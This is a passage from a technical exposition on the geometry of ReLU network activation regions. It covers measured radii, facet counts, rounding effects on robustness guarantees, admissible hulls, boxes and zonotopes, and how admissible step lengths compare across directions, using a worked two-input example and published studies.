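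The volume measures the whole region. In the example, it is the pentagon's area, 4.625. Computing it exactly from the inequalities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The largest ball inside the region is a poor substitute in high dimensions because it can miss most of the volume. It fills 79% of a square but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube. An unbounded region has infinite volume, even if it is very narrow.

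The number of facets describes a region's shape and indicates how many neurons can be the first to switch. It doesn't measure the region's size, since a tiny triangle has as many edges as a huge one.

| Measure | Value in the example | Computation | Cost with many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ℓ₂ ball around the input | radius 0.5 | one division per neuron | low once the gradients are known |
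| Largest ℓ₂ ball anywhere | radius 1.03 | one linear program | moderate |
| Number of facets | 5 | one linear program per inequality | high |
| Volume | 4.625 | no efficient exact method known | prohibitive |

### Measured radii and widths

Measured radii around real inputs are very small. In 2019 Lee and colleagues reported them for a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, that classified 98% of the test images correctly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the median ℓ₂ radius over 10,000 test images was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. The median ℓ₁ radius was 0.0053. A step of one grey level, out of 256, is about 0.0039, so for a typical image any one pixel can change by one level without switching a neuron, but the radius doesn't guarantee this for a change of two levels. No two of the 10,000 images shared an activation pattern.

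Their recurrent network, which identified speakers from sound recordings, had a median ℓ₂ radius of 0.00006, though its inputs were on a different scale. It had 512 neurons and up to 29 time steps, giving up to 14,848 inequalities. Small radii are expected because the radius is a minimum over all neurons, and with a thousand or more of them, at least one pre-activation is likely to be close to zero. In all of these networks, the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ radii ranked the inputs almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

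Regions can nevertheless extend very far in some directions. Zhang and Wu took 1,000 MNIST test images and searched each image's region for the points that the network assigned most confidently to each of the ten classes. They then recorded the distance from the image to the farthest of these points. They trained the network plainly and with two common techniques. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activations during training to have mean zero and unit standard deviation. Dropout disables randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The average distances were:

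| Learning rate | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.35 | 14.90 | 25.28 |
| 0.0001 | 23.81 | 7.61 | 25.41 |

Pixel values ran from −1 to 1 here, so opposite corners of the box of permitted images are 56 apart. On the same scale, Lee and colleagues' median radius would be 0.0012. The two networks differ, but a gap of four orders of magnitude suggests that typical regions are extremely elongated, that the images lie very close to an edge, or both.

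Zhang and Wu also computed the largest ball that fits anywhere in each region, within the pixel limits. Batch normalisation gave the smallest balls. One plausible reason is that centring the pre-activations on zero moves more hyperplanes into the part of input space where the data lie. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions that contain a decision boundary between a test image and the average image of another class. These regions were usually narrower than those containing test images. A higher learning rate made the radii more varied. All the networks had test accuracies between 97.5% and 98.3%, so networks that perform almost equally well can have very different regions. Zhang and Wu used Adam throughout, so they did not test how the choice of optimiser affects region size.

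The effects partly depend on the kind of network. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, batch normalisation and dropout both narrowed the regions around test images. The distance to the farthest point was 27.08 with plain training, 20.85 with batch normalisation and 25.25 with dropout. These distances varied less than those on MNIST.

### Facets and neighbouring regions

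In principle, every neuron can contribute a facet to the same region. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, construct networks in which this happens, but doing so requires carefully chosen weights. In the networks they trained, regions had far fewer facets. One trained network, which predicted which COVID-19 patients were at high risk, had five inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. After training, no region they examined had more than 22 of the 40 possible facets.

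For a larger test, they trained a slightly reduced version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on MNIST. Each of its regions has 26,796 inequalities, too many to test individually with linear programs, so they used a sampling method called hit-and-run, which starts inside the region, moves in random directions and records which facets it hits. They stopped when 1,000 attempts in a row had found no new facets. On average this took about 120,000 attempts and found 1,677 facets, about 6% of the inequalities.

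Sampling can prove that an inequality is needed but not that it is redundant, so 1,677 is a lower bound. Small facets are the most likely to be missed. The 200 starting points were also images of random noise, not digits. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data tend to have more facets than average, so the regions around real digits may have more facets than those sampled here.

Fan and colleagues proved bounds on the average number of facets for networks that have one hidden layer, two inputs or no biases. Gaines and Bi proved their bound of 2d without any of these restrictions. They also proved that each region has at least as many facets as there are inputs or first-layer neurons, whichever is smaller. In their experiments, the average quickly approached the upper bound. With five inputs and layers of 16 neurons, the average was 9.02 for one hidden layer, 9.61 for two and 9.80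 for four, against a bound of 10.

Gaines and Bi also studied how regions connect. For almost all choices of weights, crossing a facet switches exactly one neuron, so a region has one neighbour per facet. They enumerated the regions of small networks by starting in one region, finding its facets with linear programs and repeating this in each neighbour. The largest of these networks took up to twelve hours on 32 processors.

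With four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the number of regions grew from about 2,100 for two inputs to about 5 million for five. The diameter, meaning the number of facets crossed on the shortest route between the two regions farthest apart, did not grow. Its estimated value was 81 for two inputs and 71 for five.

Their proof shows why the number of inputs need not affect the diameter. In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line crosses each neuron's hyperplane at most once, so the diameter is at most the number of neurons. In a deeper network, the first layer's hyperplanes cut the line into segments, and each second-layer neuron can switch at most once per segment. Repeating this argument through ℓ layers of at most m neurons gives an upper bound of (m + 1)^ℓ. For the networks above, that is 17⁴ = 83,521, about a thousand times the measured diameters.

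The same enumeration shows that an average volume can be misleading. With four inputs and layers of 16 neurons, going from one hidden layer to four raised the average volume of the bounded regions from 4.3 to 107, even though the number of regions grew from 2,517 to about 624,000. This is probably because the added neurons closed off large outer regions that had been unbounded and so excluded from the average. The share of bounded regions rose from 54% to 86%.

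For images, even these methods were feasible only on part of a network. Gaines and Bi treated the early layers as fixed and examined the regions of the remaining layers, which took 5 inputs for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. Their facet counts for image data therefore describe regions in that reduced space, not in pixel space. For MNIST, they also compared the radius of the largest ball in each bounded region with the region's volume and found no close correlation.

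### Rounding

The formulas so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. The relative rounding error is largest when a pre-activation is close to zero, which is when the input lies near a facet. The positive and negative terms that make up the pre-activation then almost cancel. The rounding error depends on the size of those terms, so it can be as large as the pre-activation itself.

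Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. At the input (0.103, 0.903), the sum x₁ + x₂ is 1.006, which rounds to 1.01, so z₁₁ is computed as 0.01 instead of 0.006. The computed ℓ₂ distance to the nearest edge is then 0.0071 instead of 0.0042, and the resulting ball extends outside the region. Most real calculations of this kind keep at least seven digits, but they add hundreds of terms per neuron and the measured radii are often below a thousandth, so rounding can still matter. The error is more serious if rounding gives an early neuron the wrong sign, because the matrices Dₖ and all later gradients then belong to a neighbouring region.

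Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding error can invalidate robustness guarantees. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary has the same form as a neuron distance, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. They found perturbations smaller than the computed distance that still changed the class. Subtracting a small safety margin does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The lower bound on the radius is then safe to use. If the interval for a pre-activation contains zero, the calculation has not established that neuron's state.

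## Sets generated by chosen directions

The largest ball around an input stops at the nearest neuron's hyperplane, even if the region extends much further in other directions. In the example, its radius is 0.5, although δ₂ can increase by 2. The full system of inequalities describes the whole region but is hard to work with. In the LeNet-5 variant that Fan and colleagues sampled, regions had at least 1,677 facets on average, in 784 dimensions. A compromise is to choose a few directions in advance and build an admissible set from those alone.

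A few directions are enough to describe many realistic perturbations. For example, brightening a whole image adds a multiple of one fixed vector. Adversarial perturbations can't be described this simply, but they also seem to be concentrated in a few directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a seven-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional input space from the activation pattern. Removing an adversarial perturbation's component in this subspace eliminates about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, whereas removing its component in a random seven-dimensional subspace changes almost nothing. A guarantee limited to perturbations in the derived subspace doesn't cover the remaining third.

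### Inequalities for the coefficients

Let v₁, …, vₖ be the generating directions, and let D be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. (The diagonal matrices Dₖ, which record on/off states, are unrelated.) We now consider only perturbations of the form

δ = Dα = α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ.

Substituting this into the inequality of neuron i gives

sᵢ(zᵢ + cᵢ₁α₁ + … + cᵢₖαₖ) ≥ 0, where cᵢⱼ = aᵢ·vⱼ.

The number cᵢⱼ is the rate at which the pre-activation of neuron i changes along direction j. There are still N inequalities, but they have k unknowns instead of one per input.

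With the diagonal directions v₁ = (1, 1) and v₂ = (1, −1), the five inequalities of the example become α₁ ≥ −1/2, α₂ ≥ −1, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 2, α₁ − α₂ ≥ −1/2 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1.

The coefficients cᵢⱼ take much less computation and memory than the full gradients. In the frozen network of Lee and colleagues, one forward pass at x + vⱼ gives the coefficients for direction vⱼ at all neurons, after subtracting the pre-activations at x. For a network with a million hidden neurons and 268,203 inputs, ten directions require 10 million numbers, or about 40 megabytes, while the full gradients require about a terabyte.

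The original network applied to x + Dα is a ReLU network whose inputs are the k coefficients. Its first layer has weights W₁D and biases W₁x + b₁, and all later layers stay the same. General results about activation regions therefore apply to it, including the bound of Gaines and Bi on the average number of facets. For seven independent directions, the bound is 14, compared with 1,568 for all 784 inputs.

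### Slices

The slice is the set of all admissible perturbations of the form Dα. It is the intersection of the admissible set with the subspace that the chosen directions span, so no set of admissible perturbations in that subspace can be larger.

For a single direction vⱼ, the slice is a line segment through the input. Neuron i approaches zero along vⱼ only if sᵢcᵢⱼ is negative, and it reaches zero at the coefficient |zᵢ| / (−sᵢcᵢⱼ). The smallest such coefficient is the largest admissible one, and it equals the admissible step if vⱼ has length one. If no neuron approaches zero, the step is unlimited. In the example, the admissible steps are 1 to the right, 1 to the left, 2 upwards and 0.5 downwards.

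At an input with a tie, the admissible step may be zero. Hinz and van de Geer show that only the tied neurons matter for a sufficiently short step. At the input (2, 1), for example, z₂₂ is zero. This neuron is off in the original pattern, and we can keep that pattern over a step of positive length only in directions that don't increase x₁.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that continues past the first switch. It divides a line segment wherever a first-layer neuron switches, then divides each piece wherever a second-layer neuron switches, and continues layer by layer. On the segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), it would first divide at x₂ = 0, where z₁₁ reaches zero. On the upper piece, z₂₁ equals 2x₂ − 1, so it switches at x₂ = 0.5. No other neuron switches on the lower piece. The admissible step from (1, 1) ends at the nearest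 switch, a distance of 0.5 away.

Restricting inputs to a line makes the method exact and fast. For a fixed number of layers, its running time is polynomial in the width of the network, and it often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. *SyReNN* (2021) extends this approach to two-dimensional slices.

In *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022) apply slices to realistic image changes. They combine two changes at a time, chosen from reducing brightness, adding a patch and shifting the image. Such changes don't always follow straight lines in the input space. For example, darkening by β turns a pixel value x into max(0, x − β), so a pixel stops changing once it is black. They therefore express the changes as additional ReLU layers, with 1,568 neurons in total, and place these layers in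 front of the classifier. The combined network has only the perturbation parameters as inputs, and its activation regions are convex polytopes in the space of these parameters.

The method starts in the region that contains the unaltered image and crosses facets into neighbouring regions, skipping neurons that cannot switch anywhere in the permitted range of parameters. In each region, it solves a linear program to check whether the class can change. The gradients of the logits are constant within a region, so one sample gives the region's saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences a logit. Munakata and colleagues use these maps to find perturbations for which the class stays the same but the network relies on different parts of the image.

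They tested networks with 100 to 14,824 neurons, with a limit of two hours per run. The median running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they judged the method unsuitable for networks of practical size. Restricting the inputs to a few parameters makes each region simple, but there may still be too many regions to visit, a problem that staying in the first region avoids.

### Hulls and boxes

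A slice is easy to describe by inequalities but may have a complicated shape. Hulls and boxes are simpler sets inside it.

To construct the hull, we find the admissible steps along v₁, …, vₖ and their opposites, which gives 2k end points. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains these points. It is admissible because the end points are admissible and the admissible set is convex. In the example, the coordinate directions give the end points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −0.5), whose hull is a kite.

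A box allows each coefficient to vary independently within its own interval, −lⱼ ≤ αⱼ ≤ uⱼ. The admissible steps can't always serve as these limits, because several changes may together switch a neuron that none of them switches alone. In the example, these steps would give the box −1 ≤ δ₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ δ₂ ≤ 2. Its corner (−1, −0.5) lowers z₁₁ from 1 to −0.5, although neither change alone makes z₁₁ negative.

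To see how far a box may extend, let wᵢⱼ be the most that direction j alone can move neuron i towards zero. This is −sᵢcᵢⱼuⱼ if sᵢcᵢⱼ is negative, and sᵢcᵢⱼlⱼ otherwise. In the worst case, all directions push the neuron towards zero at once, so the box is admissible exactly if

wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₖ ≤ |zᵢ| for every neuron i.

For the hull of the box's end points, only the largest of the numbers wᵢ₁, …, wᵢₖ has to be at most |zᵢ|. In the failed box above, the two numbers for z₁₁ are 1 and 0.5. Their sum of 1.5 exceeds the pre-activation of 1, but the larger number only equals it.

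These conditions follow from formulas in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) for the extreme values of a linear function. The formulas cover attacks that change at most t pixels, each within its own limits. The convex hull of all such changes is the hull of the end points if t is 1 and the full box if t equals the number of pixels. For values of t in between, the t largest contributions determine the extreme values. The same rule gives admissible sets between the hull and the box. If the t largest of the numbers wᵢ₁, …, wᵢₖ add up to at most |zᵢ| for every neuron i, we can change any t of the k coefficients to their limits, or take any convex combination of such changes, without switching a neuron.

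The volume formula also implies that the hull of a box's end points has 1/k! of the box's volume. The failed box has an area of 5, and its hull has an area of 2.5. With ten directions, the hull fills less than one three-millionth of the box. However, a box may have to shrink a great deal to become admissible, so an admissible box is not always larger than the hull.

We can find the largest admissible box by solving a convex optimisation problem. Each wᵢⱼ is a fixed non-negative multiple of either lⱼ or uⱼ, so the conditions are linear in these limits. The box's volume is proportional to the product of the widths lⱼ + uⱼ, and its logarithm is concave, so standard solvers can maximise it. Requiring all lⱼ and uⱼ to be non-negative keeps the original input in the box.

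### Zonotopes

A box with k directions has k independent coefficients. A zonotope uses the same construction but allows more directions than dimensions. It consists of all points

p + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with every αⱼ between −r and r,

where p is its centre. In the plane, two directions give a parallelogram, while four can give an octagon. Verifiers also use zonotopes, mostly to enclose the values that a layer can produce. Here the zonotope is a set of perturbations, and it is admissible exactly if

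sᵢ(zᵢ + aᵢ·p) ≥ r(|aᵢ·v₁| + … + |aᵢ·vₘ|) for every neuron i.

For fixed directions, both sides are linear in p and r, so a linear program finds the largest r. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the example gives r = 0.35 and p = (−0.05, 0.55). The resulting octagon has an area of 3.43 and contains δ = 0. Fixing the centre at δ = 0 reduces r to 1/6 and the area to 0.78, because the lower edge of the pentagon is close to the input.

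### The choice of basis

Two sets of directions that span the same subspace give the same slice, because any combination of one set is also a combination of the other. Their hulls and boxes usually differ. The directions are often chosen for convenience, but switching to another basis of the same subspace may make the hull or box much larger or smaller.

The coordinate directions and the diagonal directions both span the plane, so the slice is the whole pentagon in either case. But the diagonal end points, (1, 1), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1), form a trapezium with an area of 2.25, while the coordinate kite has an area of 2.5. Neither hull contains the other, because (0, 2) is only in the kite and (1, 1) is only in the trapezium.

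The two sets of directions together give a hull with an area of 3.75. Adding directions never shrinks the hull, even if they lie in the span of the others. In the example, five directions would recover the whole pentagon if each pointed from the input to a different vertex. In high dimensions, finding all the vertices is impractical because their number can grow exponentially.

The largest coordinate box that contains the input is given by −0.5 ≤ δ₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ δ₂ ≤ 1.5, and its area is 3. The largest box with sides along the diagonals has the same area, with corners at (−1.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The unperturbed input lies on one of its edges, so this box excludes even tiny steps in the direction (1, −1).

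| Set | Area | Share of the pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Centred ℓ∞ ball | 1 | 22% |
| Hull of the diagonal end points | 2.25 | 49% |
| Hull of the coordinate end points | 2.5 | 54% |
| Largest coordinate box containing x₀ | 3 | 65% |
| Largest diagonal box containing x₀ | 3 | 65% |
| Octagonal zonotope | 3.43 | 74% |
| Hull of both sets of end points | 3.75 | 81% |
| Whole admissible set | 4.625 | 100% |

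Most of the coordinate box's advantage over the ball comes from having different limits on opposite sides of the input. If the box were centred on the input, its largest area would be 1, even with a different width for each coordinate. The condition for z₁₁ would require the two half-widths to add up to at most 1, and their product is largest when both are 0.5.

The coordinate kite has a smaller area than the coordinate box, but it includes an upward step of 2, while the box allows at most 1.5. The kite may therefore be more useful if we expect perturbations to follow one direction at a time. Which directions allow long steps in real networks is an empirical question.

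### Testing the vertices

A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many vertices. Because the admissible set is convex, a polytope is admissible if and only if all its vertices are. To test a vertex, we evaluate the network there and compare the activation pattern with the original. This requires no gradients, and the tests can run in parallel. POLICE, the training method that *mPOLICE* (2025) extends, uses the same fact. It gives all the chosen zones the same pattern, which makes the network affine on their convex hull.

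The number of vertices to test depends on the shape. The hull of k two-sided directions has 2k vertices, while a box has 2ᵏ. With 20 directions, the hull has 40 vertices and the box has 1,048,576. Testing the vertices is therefore practical for hulls but becomes impractical for boxes as k grows.

The inequality with the sum of the wᵢⱼ avoids testing every corner, because it gives the worst one for each neuron directly. For 20 directions, it needs 20 coefficients per neuron instead of about a million forward passes. Zonotopes can have even more vertices for the same number of dimensions, and their condition avoids testing them in the same way.

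The largest admissible steps end exactly on the boundary, where some pre-activation is zero. Rounding may then give this pre-activation the wrong sign and make the test fail. Shortening every step by, for example, 0.1% usually prevents this, but a proof still requires interval arithmetic.

All these sets contain only perturbations in the chosen subspace. If k is smaller than the number of inputs, they have zero volume in the full input space, and even a little random noise added to an admissible perturbation usually moves it out of the subspace. The noise may then switch a neuron, no matter how large the slice is.

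### Boxes that keep the class

Several methods fit boxes with different limits for each input, but they require only that the predicted class stay the same, so neurons may switch on or off inside the box. Such a box is much harder to fit than an admissible one, because a single affine formula no longer describes the network throughout.

In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues introduce Amoeba, a method that gives each input separate lower and upper limits. The shape of the set depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm gives a box, which their experiments use, and the ℓ₁ norm gives the hull of the end points.

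Amoeba maximises the sum of the logarithms of the box's widths, which is equivalent to maximising its volume. To check the class, it calculates an interval for each neuron from the intervals of the previous layer. The class cannot change if the lower bound on its logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit. Gradient descent adjusts the box's limits, with a penalty for violating this condition, and a final step shrinks the box until the condition holds. The interval bounds can be loose, so the box may be much smaller than necessary, but the class is guaranteed to stay the same inside it.

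Li and colleagues compared Amoeba with uniform boxes, which have the same width for every pixel, and with centred boxes, whose widths vary but which stay centred on the image. They used 2,000 correctly classified images per dataset. For one fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the geometric mean of Amoeba's widths was 1.41 times that of the uniform boxes and 1.33 times that of the centred boxes. Over 784 pixels, a factor of 1.33 in width makes the volume about 10⁹⁷ times as large, so volume greatly exaggerates differences in high dimensions. Amoeba took only slightly longer to run. On an MNIST network, it took 1.51 seconds, compared with 1.41 for the centred boxes and 1.26 for the uniform ones.

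Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* combines an optimiser with a more accurate verifier. Its system, MaRVeL, starts with a box that contains only the original input. At each step, a fast approximate check rules out the classes that the network can't predict anywhere in the current box. For the remaining classes, a mixed-integer linear program finds the inputs in the box with the smallest margins, using integer variables to represent the on/off states of neurons. The optimiser then uses the gradients at these inputs to determine which sides of the box to move.

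If the enlarged box contains an input with a different class, MaRVeL returns to the last verified box. It also freezes the limits that had to move to include this input, so that the optimiser does not repeat the same expansion. The search normally ends when every limit is frozen or the box hardly grows. For larger networks, MaRVeL treats only some neurons exactly and caps the solver's running time, which can make the boxes smaller but not unsafe.

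On a problem with two inputs, where a grid search could still find the optimum, MaRVeL's boxes averaged 93% of the optimal width. Two earlier methods reached at most 26%. One of them computes Amoeba's kind of box, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen reimplemented it with a different approximate verifier. On seven fully connected networks for images and for detecting malicious PDF files, MaRVeL's boxes were about five times as wide as those of either earlier method. Computing a box with MaRVeL took 34 minutes on average, even with a limit of one hour per input.

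Much of this gain comes from the verifier rather than the shape of the box. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, the largest uniform box was 0.024 wide with the loose, approximate verifier and 0.073 wide with the accurate, mixed-integer one. Allowing separate limits on each side increased the average width only slightly with the approximate verifier, to 0.027, but much more with the mixed-integer one, to 0.196.

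MaRVeL maximises the sum of the widths, which can favour different boxes than maximising the volume does. In the example, the admissible box with the largest area has a width sum of 3.5. The admissible box with 0 ≤ δ₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ δ₂ ≤ 2 has the same sum, but its area is only 2.5 and it allows no decrease in x₁.

A box that keeps the class can be larger than the admissible set. With c = 1 in the example, the class stays the same throughout the box with −0.5 ≤ δ₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ δ₂ ≤ 1.5, whose area is 5.25. In the lower part of this box, both z₁₁ and z₂₁ switch off, but z₂₂ never switches on, so the score is at least 1. With c = −1, the largest admissible coordinate box does not keep the class, because it contains the perturbation (0, −0.5), which switches no neuron but lowers the score from 1 to −1.

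## How different directions compare

The admissible step lengths in the chosen directions limit the size of any set built from those directions. In the example, a step upwards can be four times as long as a step downwards. In larger networks, the step length can be unlimited in some directions and almost zero in others.

### The admissible step

The rule for a one-dimensional slice gives the admissible step along any unit vector u. Written with the gradients aᵢ, its length is

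t(u) = min |zᵢ| / |aᵢ·u|,

where the minimum covers only the neurons that u pushes towards zero, meaning those for which zᵢ and aᵢ·u have opposite signs.

Let rᵢ be the ℓ₂ neuron distance and θᵢ the angle between u and the shortest path to the neuron's hyperplane. Each term in the minimum then equals rᵢ / cos θᵢ, so a close hyperplane stops a step early only if u points fairly directly at it. For example, the hyperplane of z₁₁ is 0.71 away from x₀, but a step to the left is at 45 degrees to the shortest path and reaches the hyperplane after a distance of 1.

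The table lists several steps from x₀. The score equals 4x₂ − 2 + c throughout the region, and the last column shows how much each step changes the score.

| Direction | Admissible step | First to switch | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.5 | z₂₁ | −2 |
| Up | 2 | z₁₂ and z₁₃ | +8 |
| Right | 1 | z₂₂ | 0 |
| Left | 1 | z₁₁ | 0 |
| Up and right, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | z₂₂ | +4 |
| Down and left, (−1, −1)/√2 | 0.71 | z₁₁ and z₂₁ | −2 |
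| Down and right, (1, −1)/√2 | 0.71 | z₂₁ | −2 |
| Up and left, (−1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | z₁₂ | +4 |

The longest step across all directions ends at the vertex farthest from the input. Here that is δ = (1, 2), at a distance of 2.24. With many inputs, finding this vertex is NP-hard in general, because it means maximising a convex function over a polyhedron. So in practice we pick candidate directions by other criteria and compute the longest step in each.

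### The nearest facet and the loss gradient

The direction straight toward the nearest facet has the shortest admissible step, so it contributes little to a large set. The opposite direction may still allow a long step, as in the example.

The loss is the number that training minimises, and for a classifier it grows as the margins shrink. Many attacks follow its gradient, the direction in which it grows fastest. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this direction is a sum of the directions that lower each margin fastest, each weighted by the predicted probability of its rival class. The example has only one margin, so its loss grows fastest in the direction that lowers that margin fastest, which is straight down. This is also the direction of the nearest facet, because the score depends on a single neuron, z₂₁, which happens to be the closest to switching.

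In larger networks, the gradient of a margin combines the gradients of all the neurons that are on in the last hidden layer. If there are k of these, with output weights of equal size and perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and each neuron's gradient has size 1/√k, compared with about 1/√d for a random direction. With 100 such neurons and 784 inputs, moving along the loss gradient changes their pre-activations nearly three times as fast as moving in a random direction. The pre-activations of neurons that support the predicted class move towards zero, and those of the others move away from it.

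The neurons' gradients in real networks are not perpendicular. Zhang and Wu measured the angles between the inward normals of the hyperplanes that define a region. The normals pointed in more similar directions in deeper layers, especially with dropout or a high learning rate, while batch normalisation made them closer to perpendicular. When the normals are similar, a step in one direction can push many neurons towards zero together. The admissible step is therefore probably shorter along a loss gradient than along a random direction, but this is an inference from the geometry.

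The fast gradient sign method, a common attack, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes every pixel by the same amount. Among perturbations with a given ℓ∞ norm, this one increases an affine function the most. If the gradient's entries resemble normally distributed noise, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is about 0.8, so the two directions probably allow steps of similar size, but they can differ greatly if a few entries dominate the gradient.

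A step along the gradient improves the output steadily until it reaches the admissible limit. Beyond that limit the gradient no longer applies, and a longer step can make the output worse (Yu and Gao, 2024, *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*).

At a tie, the gradient depends on whether we count the tied neuron as on or off. For example, z₂₂ is zero at the input (2, 1). With this neuron off, the score falls fastest straight down, by 4 per unit of distance. With it on, the score is 4x₂ − 2x₁ + 2 + c, which falls fastest in the direction (1, −2)/√5, by 4.47 per unit. Software normally treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, so it would miss the steeper direction.

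### Random directions

When the input dimension d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular gradient. If we draw u uniformly from the unit sphere, the probability that the cosine of its angle to a fixed direction exceeds τ is at most exp(−dτ²/2). Neuron i switches within a distance t along u only if cos θᵢ is greater than rᵢ/t. Since every rᵢ is at least the nearest neuron distance r, each neuron switches within t with probability at most exp(−dr²/2t²).

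The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. It applies even if the neurons are not independent. For N neurons it gives

P(t(u) < t) ≤ N exp(−dr²/2t²).

Setting the right-hand side to p and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − p,

t(u) ≥ r√d / √(2 ln(N/p)).

For d = 784, N = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the step is at least 6.3 times the nearest neuron distance. Because p appears only inside the logarithm, we can drop it for a rough estimate, which makes the step at least about √d / √(2 ln N) times the nearest neuron distance, or 7.5 times here. At that length the bound above equals 1 and gives no guarantee, but the exponential formula overestimates the true probability about tenfold. Roughly 90% of random directions therefore allow a step of 7.5 times the nearest neuron distance, even if all 1,000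 hyperplanes are equally close.

The hyperplanes are rarely all equally close, so typical steps are longer. Suppose that, near the input, the hyperplanes are evenly spread over distance. A random direction approaches a hyperplane at an average rate of 1/√(2πd), counting the rate as zero when it moves away. The first switch then typically comes at about √(2πd) times the distance to the nearest hyperplane, or 70 times for 784 inputs. The MNIST network of Lee and colleagues has a median radius of 0.0006, which suggests that a random step reaches the first switch at about 0.04. Noise that changes every pixel by one grey level has a larger norm, 0.11.

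These estimates only work in high dimension. For the example network, √d / √(2 ln N) is 0.79, which is useless because no step shorter than the nearest neuron distance can change the activation pattern.

### Axes and directions taken from data

The admissible step along a coordinate axis is how far one input can change by itself. The shortest of these steps, over all axes and both signs, equals the ℓ₁ radius, so we can also use the radii that Lee and colleagues measured to compare directions. In their MNIST network, the shortest step along the 1,568 axis directions was typically about nine times as long as the step to the nearest facet. We would expect a ratio of about eight if the gradient entries of the nearest neurons were normally distributed. The similarity suggests that these gradients are spread over many pixels.

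Brightening an image moves it along its own direction. In a network without biases, the image can move any distance this way without changing the activation pattern, but biases usually limit how far it can move. In the example, x₀ = (1, 1) can double to (2, 2) or halve to (0.5, 0.5) before a neuron switches.

Differences between data points are another natural choice of direction, because they turn one realistic input into another. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, every test image had its own activation pattern, so an admissible step from one test image towards another can never reach it.

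Moving an input along a combination of data points can affect many neurons at once. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) examines networks with one hidden layer trained on well-separated clusters of data. It uses the sum of the cluster centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Moving in this direction raises the pre-activation of every neuron with a positive output weight and lowers that of every neuron with a negative one. The paper also proves that a small perturbation can make all the hidden pre-activations positive.

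Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Steps along the leading components may be short because trained neurons have to respond to differences in the data. However, the last components do not necessarily allow long steps. If a pixel is zero in every training image, gradient descent never updates the weights attached to it, so they keep their random starting values unless weight decay, a technique that steadily shrinks weights, removes them. Changing such a pixel can therefore switch neurons even though the pixel never varies in the data.

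### Singular vectors and the null space

We can also derive directions from the inequalities. Dividing each gradient by the size of its pre-activation gives a matrix C with rows aᵢ / |zᵢ|. Each entry of Cu is the change in one pre-activation after a unit step along u, as a fraction of that pre-activation's size. If m is the largest absolute value among these entries, the shorter of the largest admissible steps along u and −u is exactly 1/m.

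The singular vectors of C are perpendicular unit vectors. Among unit vectors u, the first gives the largest Euclidean length of Cu and the last gives the smallest. For each singular vector, this length is its singular value σ. Since σ lies between m and m√N, the shorter of the two opposite steps lies between 1/σ and √N/σ, so a small singular value guarantees a long step both ways.

In the example, the singular values are 2.38 and 1.44. Along the first singular vector, about (0.21, 0.98), the input can move 2.05 forwards but only 0.51 backwards. Along the second, about (0.98, −0.21), it can move 1.02 forwards and 1.31 backwards. The hull of the four end points has an area of 2.99, compared with 2.5 for the coordinate axes. However, computing the singular vectors requires the gradients of all the neurons, and they must be recomputed for every input.

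The null space of C contains the directions u for which Cu = 0. Moving along them changes no neuron's pre-activation, so steps of any size, forward or backward, keep the activation pattern fixed. Every gradient is a combination of the rows of W₁, the first layer's weight matrix, so the later layers can't make the null space smaller, and it consists of exactly the directions with W₁u = 0.

A first layer with fewer neurons than inputs always has a null space, and the input can move any distance along it without changing the activation pattern. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, 300 first-layer neurons receive 784 inputs, so the null space contains at least 484 mutually perpendicular directions. The regions in that network are therefore unbounded, even though the radii around the images are tiny. Serra and colleagues use the same fact to count regions. The number of regions that a layer's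 hyperplanes can create depends on the rank of its weight matrix, because only movement within the row space can cross a hyperplane. First layers with at least as many neurons as inputs, like the 1,024 in Zhang and Wu's main network, usually have no null space.

A step in the null space of W₁ changes neither the activation pattern nor the logits, because the network's output depends on the input only through W₁x. The allowed range of pixel values limits how long such a step can be, but the step may still make an image unrecognizable.

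### Three different rankings

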